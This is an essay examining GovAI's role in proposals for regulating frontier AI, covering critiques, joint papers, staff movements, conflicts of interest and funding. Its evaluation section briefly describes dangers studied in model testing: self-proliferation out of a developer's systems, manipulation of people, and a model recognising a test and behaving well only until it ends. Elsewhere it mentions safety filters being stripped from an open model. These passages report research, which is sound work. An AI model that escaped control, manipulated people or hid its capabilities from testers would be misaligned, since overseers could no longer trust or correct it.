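In a group of this size, 98% means everyone but one person. This agreement is useful to know about, but it depends on whom the researchers counted as an expert. The respondents were also agreeing about what labs should do, and someone can think a company should commission audits without wanting the government to require them. The survey therefore supports the proposed standards much better than it supports licensing.

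### Who wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*?

According to a note on the first page, every author contributed "substantive ideas and/or work". This could mean writing, research, giving detailed feedback, or taking part in a workshop on a draft. Authorship did not imply that a person endorsed every claim or that their employer endorsed the paper.

The paper lists its first six names alphabetically, then the other 18 alphabetically, so Markus Anderljung's place at the top is weak evidence that GovAI led it. Both corresponding authors, Anderljung and the economist Anton Korinek, gave GovAI as one of their affiliations, which is better evidence.

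The note also distinguishes the first six authors from the rest by their roles. It credits Anderljung, along with Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI, with writing, research, convening and setting the direction of the paper. It credits Korinek, Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind and Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, with editing, convening, detailed input and setting the direction. GovAI led the paper, but employees of two frontier labs helped convene the group and decide what it would argue. This matters when the paper is cited as independent advice on how to regulate those labs.

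### Jeremy Howard's case against licensing

Leung and Anderljung had let Jeremy Howard, an outside AI researcher who co-founded the research and teaching group fast.ai, look for flaws in drafts of the paper. Yonadav Shavit, one of the paper's authors, helped him strengthen his criticisms. Anderljung and colleagues thank Howard in the acknowledgements, but they did not persuade him. A few days after the paper came out, Howard (2023) argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that its proposals could make the world much more dangerous.

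Howard started from the claim that a foundation model is a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen. Nobody can make a computer that is impossible to misuse, and he thought the same was true of these models. A government that insists on safety will therefore have to deny the public access to the models themselves and allow only a restricted service such as ChatGPT, while the companies that own the models will still have full access. If AI becomes as powerful as some people expect, he argued, these companies will have an enormous advantage over everybody else, including the governments trying to regulate them.

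Howard did not expect such an arrangement to be stable. Companies and governments afraid of falling behind would steal models or train their own, which he thought would cost about $100 million. Licensing would then fail to stop proliferation, and the best models would belong to the rich and the unscrupulous. He did not think limits on computing power would work either, because gamers own vast numbers of suitable chips and volunteers could link their computers over the internet to train a large model. To stop them, a government would have to watch what people did on their own machines.

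Howard wanted governments to regulate the use of AI instead. A model only calculates numbers, he wrote, so it cannot hurt anyone until somebody uses it. Governments could hold people liable for harmful applications, require them to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and secure the equipment that an attacker would need, such as machines that print DNA. Howard admired open-source software, which anyone may inspect and copy, and he hoped that open models would let thousands of experts find and counter threats.

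Howard also disagreed about timing. Anderljung and colleagues had written that uncertainty about the best approach "should not impede immediate action". Howard replied that perhaps it should, because bad rules can be very hard to undo. He believed there was time to wait, and cited two forecasters who put the probability of transformative AGI by 2043 at less than 1%.

Howard cited *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the joint paper of 2018, as evidence that a better approach was possible. He admired its emphasis on consultation and thought OpenAI, where its lead author, Brundage, now worked, had moved a long way from it. He exaggerated the difference, because the paper also suggested studying central access licensing, the kind of restricted access he objected to.

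### How well do the authors' replies work?

Anderljung and colleagues had raised several of Howard's objections in a section on uncertainties and limitations. They wrote that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies, that these companies might gain too much influence over the regulator, and that governments might abuse their new powers. They suggested that governments act against abuses of market dominance and support wide access to low-risk systems. They also accepted that their approach partly depended on frontier models remaining expensive to build. If millions of people had the necessary resources, they wrote, governments might do better to regulate how people use the models and to defend against dangerous uses, a view Howard would have shared.

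They also had an answer to Howard's claim that a model does no harm until somebody uses it. Before a model is released, a thief can steal it, and the company may use it internally or let paid testers try it. Rules that apply only once a product reaches the public would miss these cases. Howard could reply that a thief still has to use the model, but by then the law could do little to control it.

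Anderljung and Korinek (2024) returned to the subject in January 2024 with *Frontier AI Regulation: Safeguards Amid Rapid Progress*, an article for Lawfare, a website about law and national security. They did not mention Howard, but they agreed with him that rules on use can deal with many of the dangers and that many harmful uses of AI are already illegal. They wanted rules on development as well, and pointed to aviation, where the American government approves each new type of aircraft and also regulates who flies it and how airlines maintain it.

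They gave examples of precautions that developers have to take early. If a model can find unknown flaws in software, its developer should use it to fix them before hackers get access. A developer can also leave some material out of the training data so that the model never learns a dangerous skill. For the riskiest systems, they proposed a "safety case", in which the company has to convince the regulator that a model's risks are acceptable. The regulator would not have to prove the model unsafe, which would be difficult when the industry has far more technical expertise.

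They expected the rules to affect only a handful of rich companies, because they thought frontier models would soon cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more in computing power. But they acknowledged that the extra burden might leave even fewer companies able to compete, and they recommended subsidies for smaller developers and the use of antitrust powers.

These measures don't fully answer Howard's objection. Subsidies and antitrust law can help smaller companies compete and keep large ones from abusing their position, but they cannot remove the gap between the people who have full use of a powerful model and everyone else, because the restrictions exist to create that gap. Howard was right that the paper said little about how a society could live with it.

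His own remedy has an equally large problem, because it assumes that if everyone has powerful models, defenders will keep up with attackers. This may be true of software, where one person can find a flaw and another can fix it for everybody, but it is harder to believe of a new pathogen, which could spread around the world before anyone had made a vaccine. Openness also makes safeguards easy to remove. Anderljung and Korinek cited a study in which researchers stripped the safety filters from one of Meta's open models for less than $200.

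In their 2023 paper, Anderljung and colleagues called open-sourcing an important public good, but suggested that developers hold back frontier models with potentially dangerous capabilities until they could demonstrate that release was safe. Much of the disagreement about open-sourcing is over whether advanced AI will help attackers or defenders more, which the paper listed among the things its authors did not know. GovAI also published a separate paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023).

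Howard's view that there was plenty of time is the least convincing part of his case. Anderljung and Korinek cited a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Howard's forecasters considered a slightly different event, but that probably can't explain the large gap between the survey result and their estimate of "less than 1%" by 2043. If the survey was even roughly right, their estimate was a poor basis for waiting.

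### Testing models for extreme risks

Regulation of this kind depends on finding out what a model can do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) proposed a way to organise the testing two months before *Frontier AI Regulation* was published. Developers already checked their models for problems such as racial bias and false statements. The paper called for them to test also for the potential to cause disasters, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

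They distinguished dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could cause extreme harm, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it would tend to. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including hacking, manipulating people, helping to build weapons, and self-proliferation, in which a model breaks out of its developer's systems and earns money to pay for more computing power. As a rule of thumb, they advised developers to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued harmful aims of its own.

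The tests would continue through the life of a model:

1. Before a large training run, the developer tests smaller models and uses the results to predict what the new one will be able to do.
2. During training it repeats the tests at regular intervals. If the results are worrying enough, it pauses the run, changes its methods or trains a weaker model.
3. Before release, outside researchers and auditors test the model too, and the developer decides whether to release it and with what safeguards.
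4. After release, the developer watches for unexpected behaviour, designs new tests in response and can restrict or withdraw the model.

Some of this work had already begun. The evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. DeepMind was working on a game called "Make-me-say", in which a model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

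Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged that testing has limits. Testers can't check for a danger nobody has thought of, and a model may have abilities they don't know how to bring out. According to Anderljung and Korinek, GPT-3 had been widely available to researchers for nine months before anyone discovered how much better it performed when asked to think step by step. A sophisticated enough model might also recognise a test and behave well only until it was over. And if developers train their models to pass particular tests, a good result will mean little, as when Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests. Shevlane and colleagues suggested keeping some tests private to guard against this.

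Safety tests are better at showing that a model is unsafe than that it is safe. One tester getting a model to help plan an attack is enough to show that it can, but another tester might succeed where the first one failed. This matters for licensing, because a regulator has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

Shevlane, the second author Sebastian Farquhar and the last author Allan Dafoe all worked at DeepMind. GovAI's Ben Garfinkel was the third author and Anderljung the ninth. The acknowledgements list the participants in two events in February 2023, an online discussion of the paper's topic and a one-day workshop on dangerous capabilities. Leung, then at OpenAI, was one of the workshop's three organisers. Nothing in the paper suggests that GovAI brought the group together, so it is fairest to say that GovAI joined the project rather than led it.

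### Institutions for the whole world

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues considered what international bodies could do, because a country that regulates its own developers is still exposed to models from elsewhere. They also worried that competition between countries would discourage each from regulating strictly, and that poorer countries might get little benefit from systems that companies designed for richer customers. They described four possible institutions, each with precedents in other fields.

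| Institution | A precedent | What it would do | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Bring experts together to establish what they agree on about risks and opportunities | Little existing research, and political interference |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | International Civil Aviation Organization | Set safety standards, help countries to apply them and perhaps check that they do | AI changes faster than standards, and countries may not want to take part |
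| Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries | Develop or buy advanced AI and make it available to people who lack it | Access alone may not help much, and the technology could spread to people who misuse it |
| AI Safety Project | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Give leading researchers the computers and models they need to work on safety | Companies may refuse access, and researchers may leave the labs where they are most useful |

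The Governance Organization is closest to what Anderljung and colleagues proposed for individual countries. To persuade governments to join, Ho and colleagues suggested giving members access to advanced AI or computing resources. Members could also refuse to import AI from countries without the organisation's approval, just as countries already refuse flights from places without certification from the aviation body. Stricter measures, such as data centre inspections, would be harder to agree on because governments would fear that inspectors might learn their secrets.

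The authors did not claim that their four models were the best possible, and their assessments were lukewarm. They thought the Commission worthwhile in most circumstances but doubted that it could build a consensus if it also aimed for broad political representation. They were unsure whether the Collaborative would help poorer countries more than other forms of aid would. The paper is more useful as a survey of options and their problems than as a plan for governments to carry out.

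As with the paper on testing, DeepMind led and GovAI joined. Ho, Barnhart and Dafoe worked at DeepMind. Only Robert Trager, the third author, listed GovAI as an affiliation, and he also listed Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government.

### Computing power as a means of control

National and international regulators can supervise large training runs only if they know about them. Ho and colleagues hoped that the enormous computing power these runs require would make them easier to track. Sastry, Heim and colleagues developed this idea at length in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

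Developers need data, algorithms and compute to make an AI system. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to control, but compute comes from physical chips, and Sastry and colleagues thought four properties made it suitable for governance. It is detectable, because a large project often needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because someone can prevent a buyer from getting the chips. It is quantifiable, so a regulator can measure how much a developer has used. Finally, its supply chain is highly concentrated, because only a few companies can carry out some of the key steps.

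The authors argued that governments and others could use these properties to see what developers were doing, to influence who builds which systems, and to enforce rules. They described 12 possible mechanisms. To see more, a government could require cloud companies to report large training runs, or countries could keep an international register of AI chips. To influence development, governments could direct compute towards beneficial projects, share it more evenly among countries or build a very large AI system together. To enforce rules, chip makers could limit how their chips connect to one another, so that nobody could combine too many of them. Risky training runs could also require the consent of several parties.

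The authors disagreed widely about which of these mechanisms were desirable, if any, and did not recommend all of them. A few were already being piloted, while others still needed fundamental research. The authors also warned that badly designed controls could invade privacy, expose commercial secrets and concentrate power. Better algorithms and chips would let developers do more with less computing power, and specialised models that need little of it could also be dangerous.

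To reduce these risks, Sastry and colleagues proposed that governments leave small-scale computing alone, use methods that protect privacy, and control compute only where acting after the harm would be too late. They also proposed that governments review the controls periodically and provide legal and procedural safeguards.

The exemption for small-scale computing partly addresses Howard's fear that governments would end up monitoring home computers. But it leaves those computers outside the controls, and he had also predicted that volunteers would link them together to train large models. If that became practical on a large scale, a government would have to either accept the gap or do the monitoring that the exemption was meant to avoid. Controls on compute are therefore easiest to defend while frontier models need large data centres full of specialised chips.

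GovAI shared the lead on this paper with OpenAI and Cambridge. The three corresponding authors were Lennart Heim for GovAI, Girish Sastry for OpenAI and Haydn Belfield for Cambridge. Unlike in *Frontier AI Regulation*, the authors appear in approximate order of contribution. The first eight are the primary authors, who did most to shape the direction and content. Three of them (Heim, Anderljung and Julian Hazell) listed GovAI as an affiliation, and three (Sastry, Miles Brundage and O'Keefe) listed OpenAI.

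Work on the paper began well before its publication. In July 2023, Ho and colleagues cited a version that listed Brundage first and Sastry second. An OpenAI employee was listed first both then and in the published paper, but the change of order shows how much the division of work on such papers can shift before publication. The author note has the same disclaimer about endorsement as *Frontier AI Regulation*.

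## How did people move between GovAI, the AI companies and government?

Three of the six people who convened the group that wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* worked for frontier labs: Joslyn Barnhart at Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe at OpenAI. All three already had connections to GovAI. When GovAI announced its relaunch as a nonprofit, it listed Barnhart as Applied Research Lead on its core team, and Leung and O'Keefe as affiliates.

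### Who moved, and when

GovAI's reports and press coverage give good dates for some of these moves. For others, the best evidence is the employer a person listed on a paper, which shows only that they had moved by the time the paper came out.

| Person | Place in the GovAI network | Next post | When they moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles Brundage | Researcher at FHI, later a GovAI affiliate | OpenAI | Between 2018 and April 2020 |
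| Jade Leung | GovAI's first head of research and partnerships | OpenAI, then Britain's AI Safety Institute | 2021, then October 2023 |
| Allan Dafoe | GovAI's founder and director | DeepMind | 2021 |
| Toby Shevlane | Member of FHI, due to become a GovAI research fellow | DeepMind | By May 2023 |
| Joslyn Barnhart | GovAI's applied research lead | DeepMind | By July 2023 |
| Cullen O'Keefe | GovAI affiliate | OpenAI | By July 2023 |
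| Anne le Roux | GovAI's head of partnerships | Anthropic | Early 2023 |
| Emma Bluemke | GovAI's research manager | Anthropic | By May 2024 |
| Lennart Heim | GovAI researcher | RAND, an American think tank | By May 2024 |

Some have since moved again. According to GovAI's 2026 *Team* page, O'Keefe is director of research at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, and Shevlane is chief executive of Mantic, a forecasting company he co-founded. Dafoe and Barnhart are still at Google DeepMind. All four are GovAI affiliates.

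Leung is the only one of the nine who went from GovAI to a frontier lab and then to a government. She worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023 (Tech.eu, *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister's AI adviser*, 2025) and became its governance lead in June 2022, according to BusinessCloud. In October 2023, three months after *Frontier AI Regulation* came out, she left to become chief technology officer of the AI Safety Institute, a new British government body that tests advanced models. TIME's profile *Jade Leung* reports that she took a large pay cut. She told the magazine that a body representing the public should decide how to govern AI, rather than the companies that develop it. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI, and Markson (2025), in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*, reported that she would divide her time between the two jobs.

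Dafoe, GovAI's founder, stayed at DeepMind, where his responsibilities grew. By July 2024, according to the biography he gives in *Select Recorded Talks*, he oversaw the company's tests for dangerous capabilities, its risk assessments, its plans for reducing the risks and its policy work on frontier AI. He was thus running much of the work that the joint papers had urged frontier labs to do. The same biography calls him a trustee of GovAI, whose board he left that year.

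The two people who went to Anthropic had mostly worked as managers at GovAI. Le Roux helped to set up GovAI after it left Oxford and later became chief of staff to Anthropic's president. Bluemke ran GovAI's fellowships and left to build new programmes at Anthropic. She had also co-written the 2023 survey on what AGI labs should do. Their moves show that Anthropic valued GovAI's organisers as well as its authors, but they are little help in explaining how any joint paper came about.

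People also moved from AI companies to GovAI. Sam Manning, whom GovAI hired in 2023 to study how automation affects workers, had done research at OpenAI. Jonas Schuett, who leads GovAI's work on risk management, had been an intern in Google DeepMind's public policy team and had advised the British government on regulating AI.

### What a former colleague can do

Former colleagues who now work at a company can make a joint paper easier. They can explain how the company really trains and tests its models, suggest other employees who would make good authors, and reassure those employees that the organisers are competent and fair. They can also guide the draft through whatever review their employer requires, which may matter a great deal when the paper is about how governments should regulate that employer.

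The evidence is strongest for recruitment, because the author note in *Frontier AI Regulation* credits Barnhart, Leung and O'Keefe with convening. They probably supplied information too, since the note also credits them with writing, research or detailed input. But the note does not show which facts came from inside the companies, and many of the paper's examples were already public.

The employees presumably had their companies' permission to sign. The disclaimers make clear that signing did not commit their employers to anything, which must have made permission easier to give. Only drafts, emails or the participants could show who asked for the disclaimers and whether a company wanted changes in return for permission.

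Some people wrote papers with a company's staff before they took a job there. Brundage was at FHI when he wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* with three OpenAI employees, and he later joined OpenAI. The year before she joined OpenAI, Leung contributed to the 2020 paper on verifiable claims, which people at OpenAI and Cambridge organised. Dafoe was working with DeepMind researchers on *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* by August 2019, about two years before he joined DeepMind. Writing a paper together helps a company find out whether it wants to hire someone, so the papers probably led to some of the jobs, which then made later papers easier.

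The field's small size may partly explain these moves. Few people worked on AI governance in 2018, when GovAI itself was still tiny, so companies had few specialists to hire and researchers had few people to ask about the labs' work. Many of them would have met whether or not GovAI existed. The field's size explains the earlier moves better than the later ones, because by 2023 the field had grown and GovAI was training newcomers itself.

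### Fellowships as a supply route

GovAI's fellowship started with four people and little structure. Bluemke added seminars, career advice and practical policy work, and the programme grew to 81 people in 2025.

Heim arrived at GovAI as a winter fellow with limited experience, became a research scholar and then joined the staff. Within two years he was one of the best-known specialists on computing power and AI. GovAI described him as "in many ways an advertisement for our talent development efforts". He was a corresponding author of the 2024 paper on computing power, so in this case a former fellow helped lead a joint paper.

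He seems to have been unusual among the papers' leaders, most of whom had joined the network before the fellowship programme was large. Fellowships therefore explain little of how the group behind *Frontier AI Regulation* came together. They matter more for later papers and policies, because former fellows now work in many of the institutions that would write them.

Fellows have gone to OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Others have gone to Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), the European Union's AI Office and the US Department of Commerce. Some have joined think tanks, including the AI Now Institute, a prominent critic of large technology companies, so the programme doesn't only produce people who are friendly to the labs.

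According to GovAI, about 60% of alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the rest are in graduate education, temporary posts or other fields, including technical AI safety. If the same share of the 2025 fellows found such jobs, about 49 of them would enter the field, which is more than GovAI's full-time staff at the end of 2025.

The 60% figure is weaker evidence of the fellowship's effect. GovAI accepted only about one applicant in 270 in 2024, and the people it chose might have found good jobs anyway. In a survey of alumni that GovAI reported in early 2025, the average respondent thought the programme had advanced their career by a year and increased their future impact by half. But respondents can't easily know what they would have done otherwise, and those who found the programme most useful may have been the most likely to reply. GovAI also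 names employers without saying how many alumni work for companies and how many for governments. That breakdown would be more useful here than the total.

In the survey, alumni attributed a large part of the fellowship's value to its effect on their professional networks, and GovAI responded by planning more events for current and former fellows. Each alumnus at a lab or ministry is another contact who might respond to someone organising a future joint paper.

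### Secondments to government

GovAI also lends its staff to governments. Markus Anderljung worked in Britain's Cabinet Office as a senior policy specialist in 2022. He then returned to GovAI and led the paper *Frontier AI Regulation* in 2023. Other staff have worked at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and at the AI Security Institute. Two more went to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that does economic and policy research.

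A person on secondment does the host's work, so the department gets expertise that it may not be able to hire. GovAI presents secondments as a remedy for a shortage of expertise, and that shortage is real. But the person also brings back knowledge of what officials want and whom to approach. Outsiders can see what GovAI advised in a published response to a government consultation, but they can seldom tell what someone on secondment contributed inside the department.

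An event at GovAI's London office in November 2025 suggests how familiar these circles had become. GovAI had invited people to discuss the two years since Britain's first AI safety summit. The speakers included the government's AI minister, a Google DeepMind researcher, and Leung, as the prime minister's adviser. The panel included Nitarshan Rajkumar of Anthropic, who had published a paper on AI agents with Anderljung and others earlier that year. Such contact is useful to everyone involved, which is also why some people outside the circle worry about it.

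### The objection of 2021

When GovAI announced on the Effective Altruism Forum that Dafoe would co-lead it while working at DeepMind, a reader using the name ofer asked whether it would continue to study how states should regulate AI companies. Regulation could affect the share price of DeepMind's owner, Alphabet, so the reader worried that a DeepMind employee leading GovAI would have a severe conflict of interest over anything it did, or avoided doing, about regulation.

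To show that the problem was real, ofer quoted GovAI's own research agenda, which included questions about when the state should get involved in AI development, what legal tools it could use to control AI companies, and how the companies were likely to react. Ofer asked how Dafoe's new job would affect this part of the agenda.

Anderljung replied that GovAI would keep studying regulation. He said that most of its policy work so far had been cautious and had seldom taken a position on whether there should be more regulation, or praised particular companies. GovAI had not yet decided how to manage conflicts of interest, but he expected people to recuse themselves from decisions in which they had a clear conflict, such as a ranking of how responsibly different labs behaved. He also expected GovAI to have other leaders besides Dafoe, and a board without a majority from industry, policy or academia.

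Finally, he pointed out that most of GovAI's collaborators would have other employers and that GovAI would not manage them closely. He offered this as context, but it also means GovAI would have less power to impose a view on collaborators, while their employers would have more.

The reply was candid about what GovAI had yet to decide, but it didn't quite answer the question. Past caution about regulation was little reassurance, since Anderljung himself said GovAI was moving towards more concrete advice to policymakers. Less than two years after its relaunch, GovAI led a paper that discussed licences for frontier labs.

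In January 2022 ofer withdrew the claim that the law obliged Alphabet to try to maximise its share price, calling it "somewhere between inaccurate and wrong", but added that the main points still stood. That seems right, because an employee may be reluctant to damage an employer's business whatever the law requires of its directors.

### Who sat on the boards

GovAI reduced the problem at its relaunch by giving Dafoe only an advisory role. But he still chaired the advisory board, and two other members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. When *Frontier AI Regulation* came out, three of GovAI's five advisers held formal positions at companies the proposed rules would cover. A fourth, Ajeya Cotra, worked for GovAI's largest funder.

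Whether this kept to Anderljung's plan to avoid an industry majority depends on whether OpenAI's directors count as industry. Toner and McCauley were not OpenAI employees. Toner worked mainly at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank, and McCauley was a technology entrepreneur. Their position differed from Dafoe's because a director's job is to supervise the company. But directors also have duties to the organisation they oversee, so both would have had a conflict of interest if GovAI had been deciding whether to publish a harsh assessment of OpenAI.

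GovAI promised to follow the board's recommendations, but they were not binding while Effective Ventures was legally responsible for GovAI.

Toner and McCauley were no longer directors of OpenAI by the time Dafoe and Cotra left in 2024. GovAI's 2026 *Team* page lists four directors, no longer including Toby Ord, and doesn't show a post at a frontier lab for any of them. GovAI had removed the most obvious conflict of interest among its directors, but only after helping to write most of the joint papers.

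### What recusal can cover

GovAI wrote a conflict-of-interest policy while Effective Ventures was still its sponsor. Garfinkel, as director, had the final say on most matters. Under the policy, GovAI would ask staff and affiliates with a moderate or strong conflict to stay out of the relevant decision. Those with a strong conflict were also not to offer opinions or other input that might bias it. GovAI acknowledged that Dafoe's dual role called for particular care.

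Recusal suits Anderljung's example well. If GovAI were about to publish a ranking of labs, Dafoe could leave the discussion and let Garfinkel decide. Readers could then be fairly confident that DeepMind had not chosen its own place. But Garfinkel would still know that the chairman of his advisory board worked for one of the labs. Outsiders would also have to trust that the recusal had happened, because the policy doesn't define a moderate or strong conflict or commit GovAI to publishing recusals.

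This scheme is much harder to apply to a joint paper. GovAI listed Leung and O'Keefe as affiliates at its relaunch, and the policy covers affiliates. Since licensing would have directly affected OpenAI, their conflict over *Frontier AI Regulation* was presumably strong. GovAI could have excluded them from its own decision to take part, but excluding them from the paper would have defeated much of the purpose of writing it jointly. For co-authors, the practical safeguard is disclosure, and the paper stated where its authors worked. Readers could then allow for bias in its arguments, though they would have to decide in which direction. A lab's employees might oppose licensing because it would cost their company money, or favour it because, as Jeremy Howard feared, it would protect their company from competitors.

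Recusal also does little to address the second half of ofer's complaint, about what GovAI might avoid doing. People can only recuse themselves from a decision, and if nobody proposes a study that would embarrass DeepMind, there is no decision to make. Recusal is equally unhelpful with people who hope to work at a lab one day. They have a reason to be tactful about a possible employer but no current conflict to declare. Such hopes are realistic, because GovAI has a record of placing staff and fellows at the labs.

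This is a reason to look carefully at GovAI's choice of topics, but it does not show that GovAI dropped any. Some of its work has given companies reason to dislike it. In 2025, for instance, its researchers criticised safety policies that let a company weaken its safeguards because a competitor had released a similarly risky model.

Ofer also suggested a stricter rule on funding. GovAI had said that it did "not currently accept funding from private companies". Ofer wanted it to rule out such funding permanently, because the possibility of a future donation could influence people. Ofer also asked whether "private" covered publicly traded companies such as Alphabet. A funding ban is easier to check than recusal, since nobody has to judge their own motives. In the written policy, GovAI used the clearer phrase "for-profit organisations" but kept the word "currently".

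## Who paid for GovAI's work, and what did the money buy?

Foundations and individual donors pay for GovAI's work. The largest funder, Open Philanthropy, recommended at least $15.8 million in grants to GovAI between May 2020 and June 2025. It "recommends" grants because it mostly directs other people's money. Most of its funds come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy (2025) called Good Ventures its "main funder" in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*. Both organisations publish short descriptions of the grants, but the descriptions do not always agree.

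### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy's list of its grants up to February 2025 has ten entries for GovAI. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) adds a later grant and mentions another from the month before, whose size it doesn't give. The most common purpose is general support, which means money for an organisation as a whole rather than for a named project.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
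|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $450,000 | General support |
| December 2021 | $2,537,600 | Two years of research and training |
| Between December 2021 and May 2023 | $50,532 | A workshop on compute |
| Between December 2021 and May 2023 | $19,200 | A research assistant |
| May 2023 | $3,000,000 | General support |
| October 2024 | $2,500,000 | General support |
| November 2024 | $400,000 | General support over two years |
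| November 2024 | $600,000 | General support over three years |
| February 2025 | $2,995,207 | General support, in two grants |
| February 2025 | $441,613 | Research and training |
| May 2025 | Not stated | Not stated |
| June 2025 | $2,800,000 | General support |

Open Philanthropy at one point listed the May 2023 grant as $1.5 million, with a note that it had updated the amount in March 2024. Good Ventures lists it as $3 million, with a note of another update in July 2024. Both describe general support that followed the December 2021 grant, so this was one grant that grew, and adding both figures to the total would count $1.5 million twice. The two grants of November 2024 could be mistaken for one because they have the same title and date, but Open Philanthropy lists them separately, with different amounts and lengths.

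If both updates were increases, Open Philanthropy had recommended at most about $4.6 million by February 2024, when the paper on computing power came out. In that case, more than two-thirds of the known money came after GovAI had published *Frontier AI Regulation* and co-led the compute paper. That later money cannot have paid for those papers, though their success may have helped attract it.

Open Philanthropy also supported these researchers before the period the table covers. In 2017 it recommended a grant of about $300,000 to Yale for research on the global politics of AI led by Allan Dafoe, and it was a major funder of FHI.

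GovAI could not receive the first two grants in the table directly because it was not yet a legal entity. The 2020 grant went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that helps university researchers working on such risks. According to Open Philanthropy, GovAI planned to use it for visits by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher. The December 2021 grant was more than five times as large and went through the Centre for Effective Altruism. GovAI intended to spend it on research and on what Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — AI Field Building* calls "a talent pipeline".

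### Other donors

By July 2022, GovAI had also received over $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Centre for the Governance of AI*. The fund distributes money from a few rich donors, largely to groups that work on threats to humanity's survival. Open Philanthropy had given nearly $3 million by then.

GovAI names its other large donors in its annual reports but does not say how much each one gave. For 2023 GovAI thanked the Waking Up Foundation, the Fickel Family Foundation and an anonymous donor, and it received over $100,000 in small donations. In 2024 the list included Frank Batten IV, several anonymous donors and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy people on giving and has close ties to effective altruism. Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both gave in 2025.

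### What GovAI spent

GovAI's spending tripled in two years, from $3.9 million in 2023 to $6.07 million in 2024 and $11.9 million in 2025. Over the same period, the full-time staff roughly doubled and the fellowship more than tripled.

GovAI spent most of the money on people. In 2023 it spent $2.5 million on staff and contractors, $1.1 million on overheads and $200,000 on travel and venues. Staff costs, including the fellows' pay, were about 60% of the budget in each of the next two years.

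Premises and equipment rose from 10% of GovAI's spending in 2024 to about 20% in 2025, when it was fitting out its new London office. The increase, from roughly $0.6 million to $2.4 million, made up about 30% of the total growth in spending that year. Some of this was a one-off cost. GovAI expects visitors, officials and company staff to meet at the office, so the money also bought a place for the kind of contact that has led to joint papers.

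In the spring of 2024, GovAI expected a new commitment from Open Philanthropy that would cover most of its expenses for two years, including some growth. The grants roughly matched that expectation. Between July 2024 and June 2025, Open Philanthropy added about $11.2 million, counting the increase to the 2023 grant. That equals a little over 60% of what GovAI spent in 2024 and 2025 together. The true share could be higher, because the sum leaves out the May 2025 grant, or lower, because GovAI may spend some of the $11.2 million later. One of the November 2024 grants, for example, was meant to last three years.

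GovAI's budget also leaves out part of the cost of the joint papers. *Frontier AI Regulation*, for example, had three Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees helping to convene its authors, and their companies were presumably paying them. GovAI can refuse donations from companies and still depend on them for their employees' time.

Some of the fellows went on to work for the companies, so a donor who gave to GovAI to strengthen outside scrutiny of those companies also paid to train some of their future staff.

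### Choosing whom to fund

A funder can influence a field by deciding which researchers can afford to work in it, even if it never comments on a paper. Open Philanthropy classed all its grants to GovAI under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". It was looking for people who took those risks seriously, and GovAI had done so from the start.

Open Philanthropy listed the Committee for Effective Altruism Support as the investigator for the 2020 grant and wrote that the committee's "aggregated judgments" had determined the amount. It referred readers to its earlier write-ups for the arguments for and against. GovAI's staff reviewed the description of the 2020 grant before it was published, which was a sensible check on its accuracy but means it was not wholly independent. The descriptions of the later, larger grants are only a few sentences long and do not explain how Open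 Philanthropy assessed GovAI's results or why it chose a particular sum.

Open Philanthropy also recommended $5,423,018 from its AI programme to Oxford University for an AI governance initiative, more than any single grant it made to GovAI. Toby Ord, a GovAI director at the time, was a senior researcher there. Open Philanthropy was thus still funding AI governance research at Oxford after GovAI had left and the university had closed FHI.

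Open Philanthropy's funding decisions probably affected the amount of this research more than the beliefs of GovAI's researchers did. Dafoe's research agenda, which included questions about state control of AI companies, came out two years before the first grant in the table. The Yale grant came before the agenda, but it went to a researcher who was already working on the subject. Without this money, Dafoe and his colleagues might have held much the same opinions but had far fewer people to do the research.

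The effect on research that was never funded is harder to measure. With a few million dollars, a researcher with a different view of AI might have written an equally useful paper on regulation. A list of successful grants does not show who applied to Open Philanthropy and was rejected, or who never applied because they expected to be rejected.

### The freedom and limits of general support

About 80% of the money in the table was for general support, which is good evidence against the simplest suspicion, that Open Philanthropy was ordering papers with particular conclusions. If a GovAI researcher wanted to study whether licences would protect the largest labs from competition, for example, the director could approve the study using general support. If the only money available was a grant for a project on computer chips, GovAI would have to find another donor.

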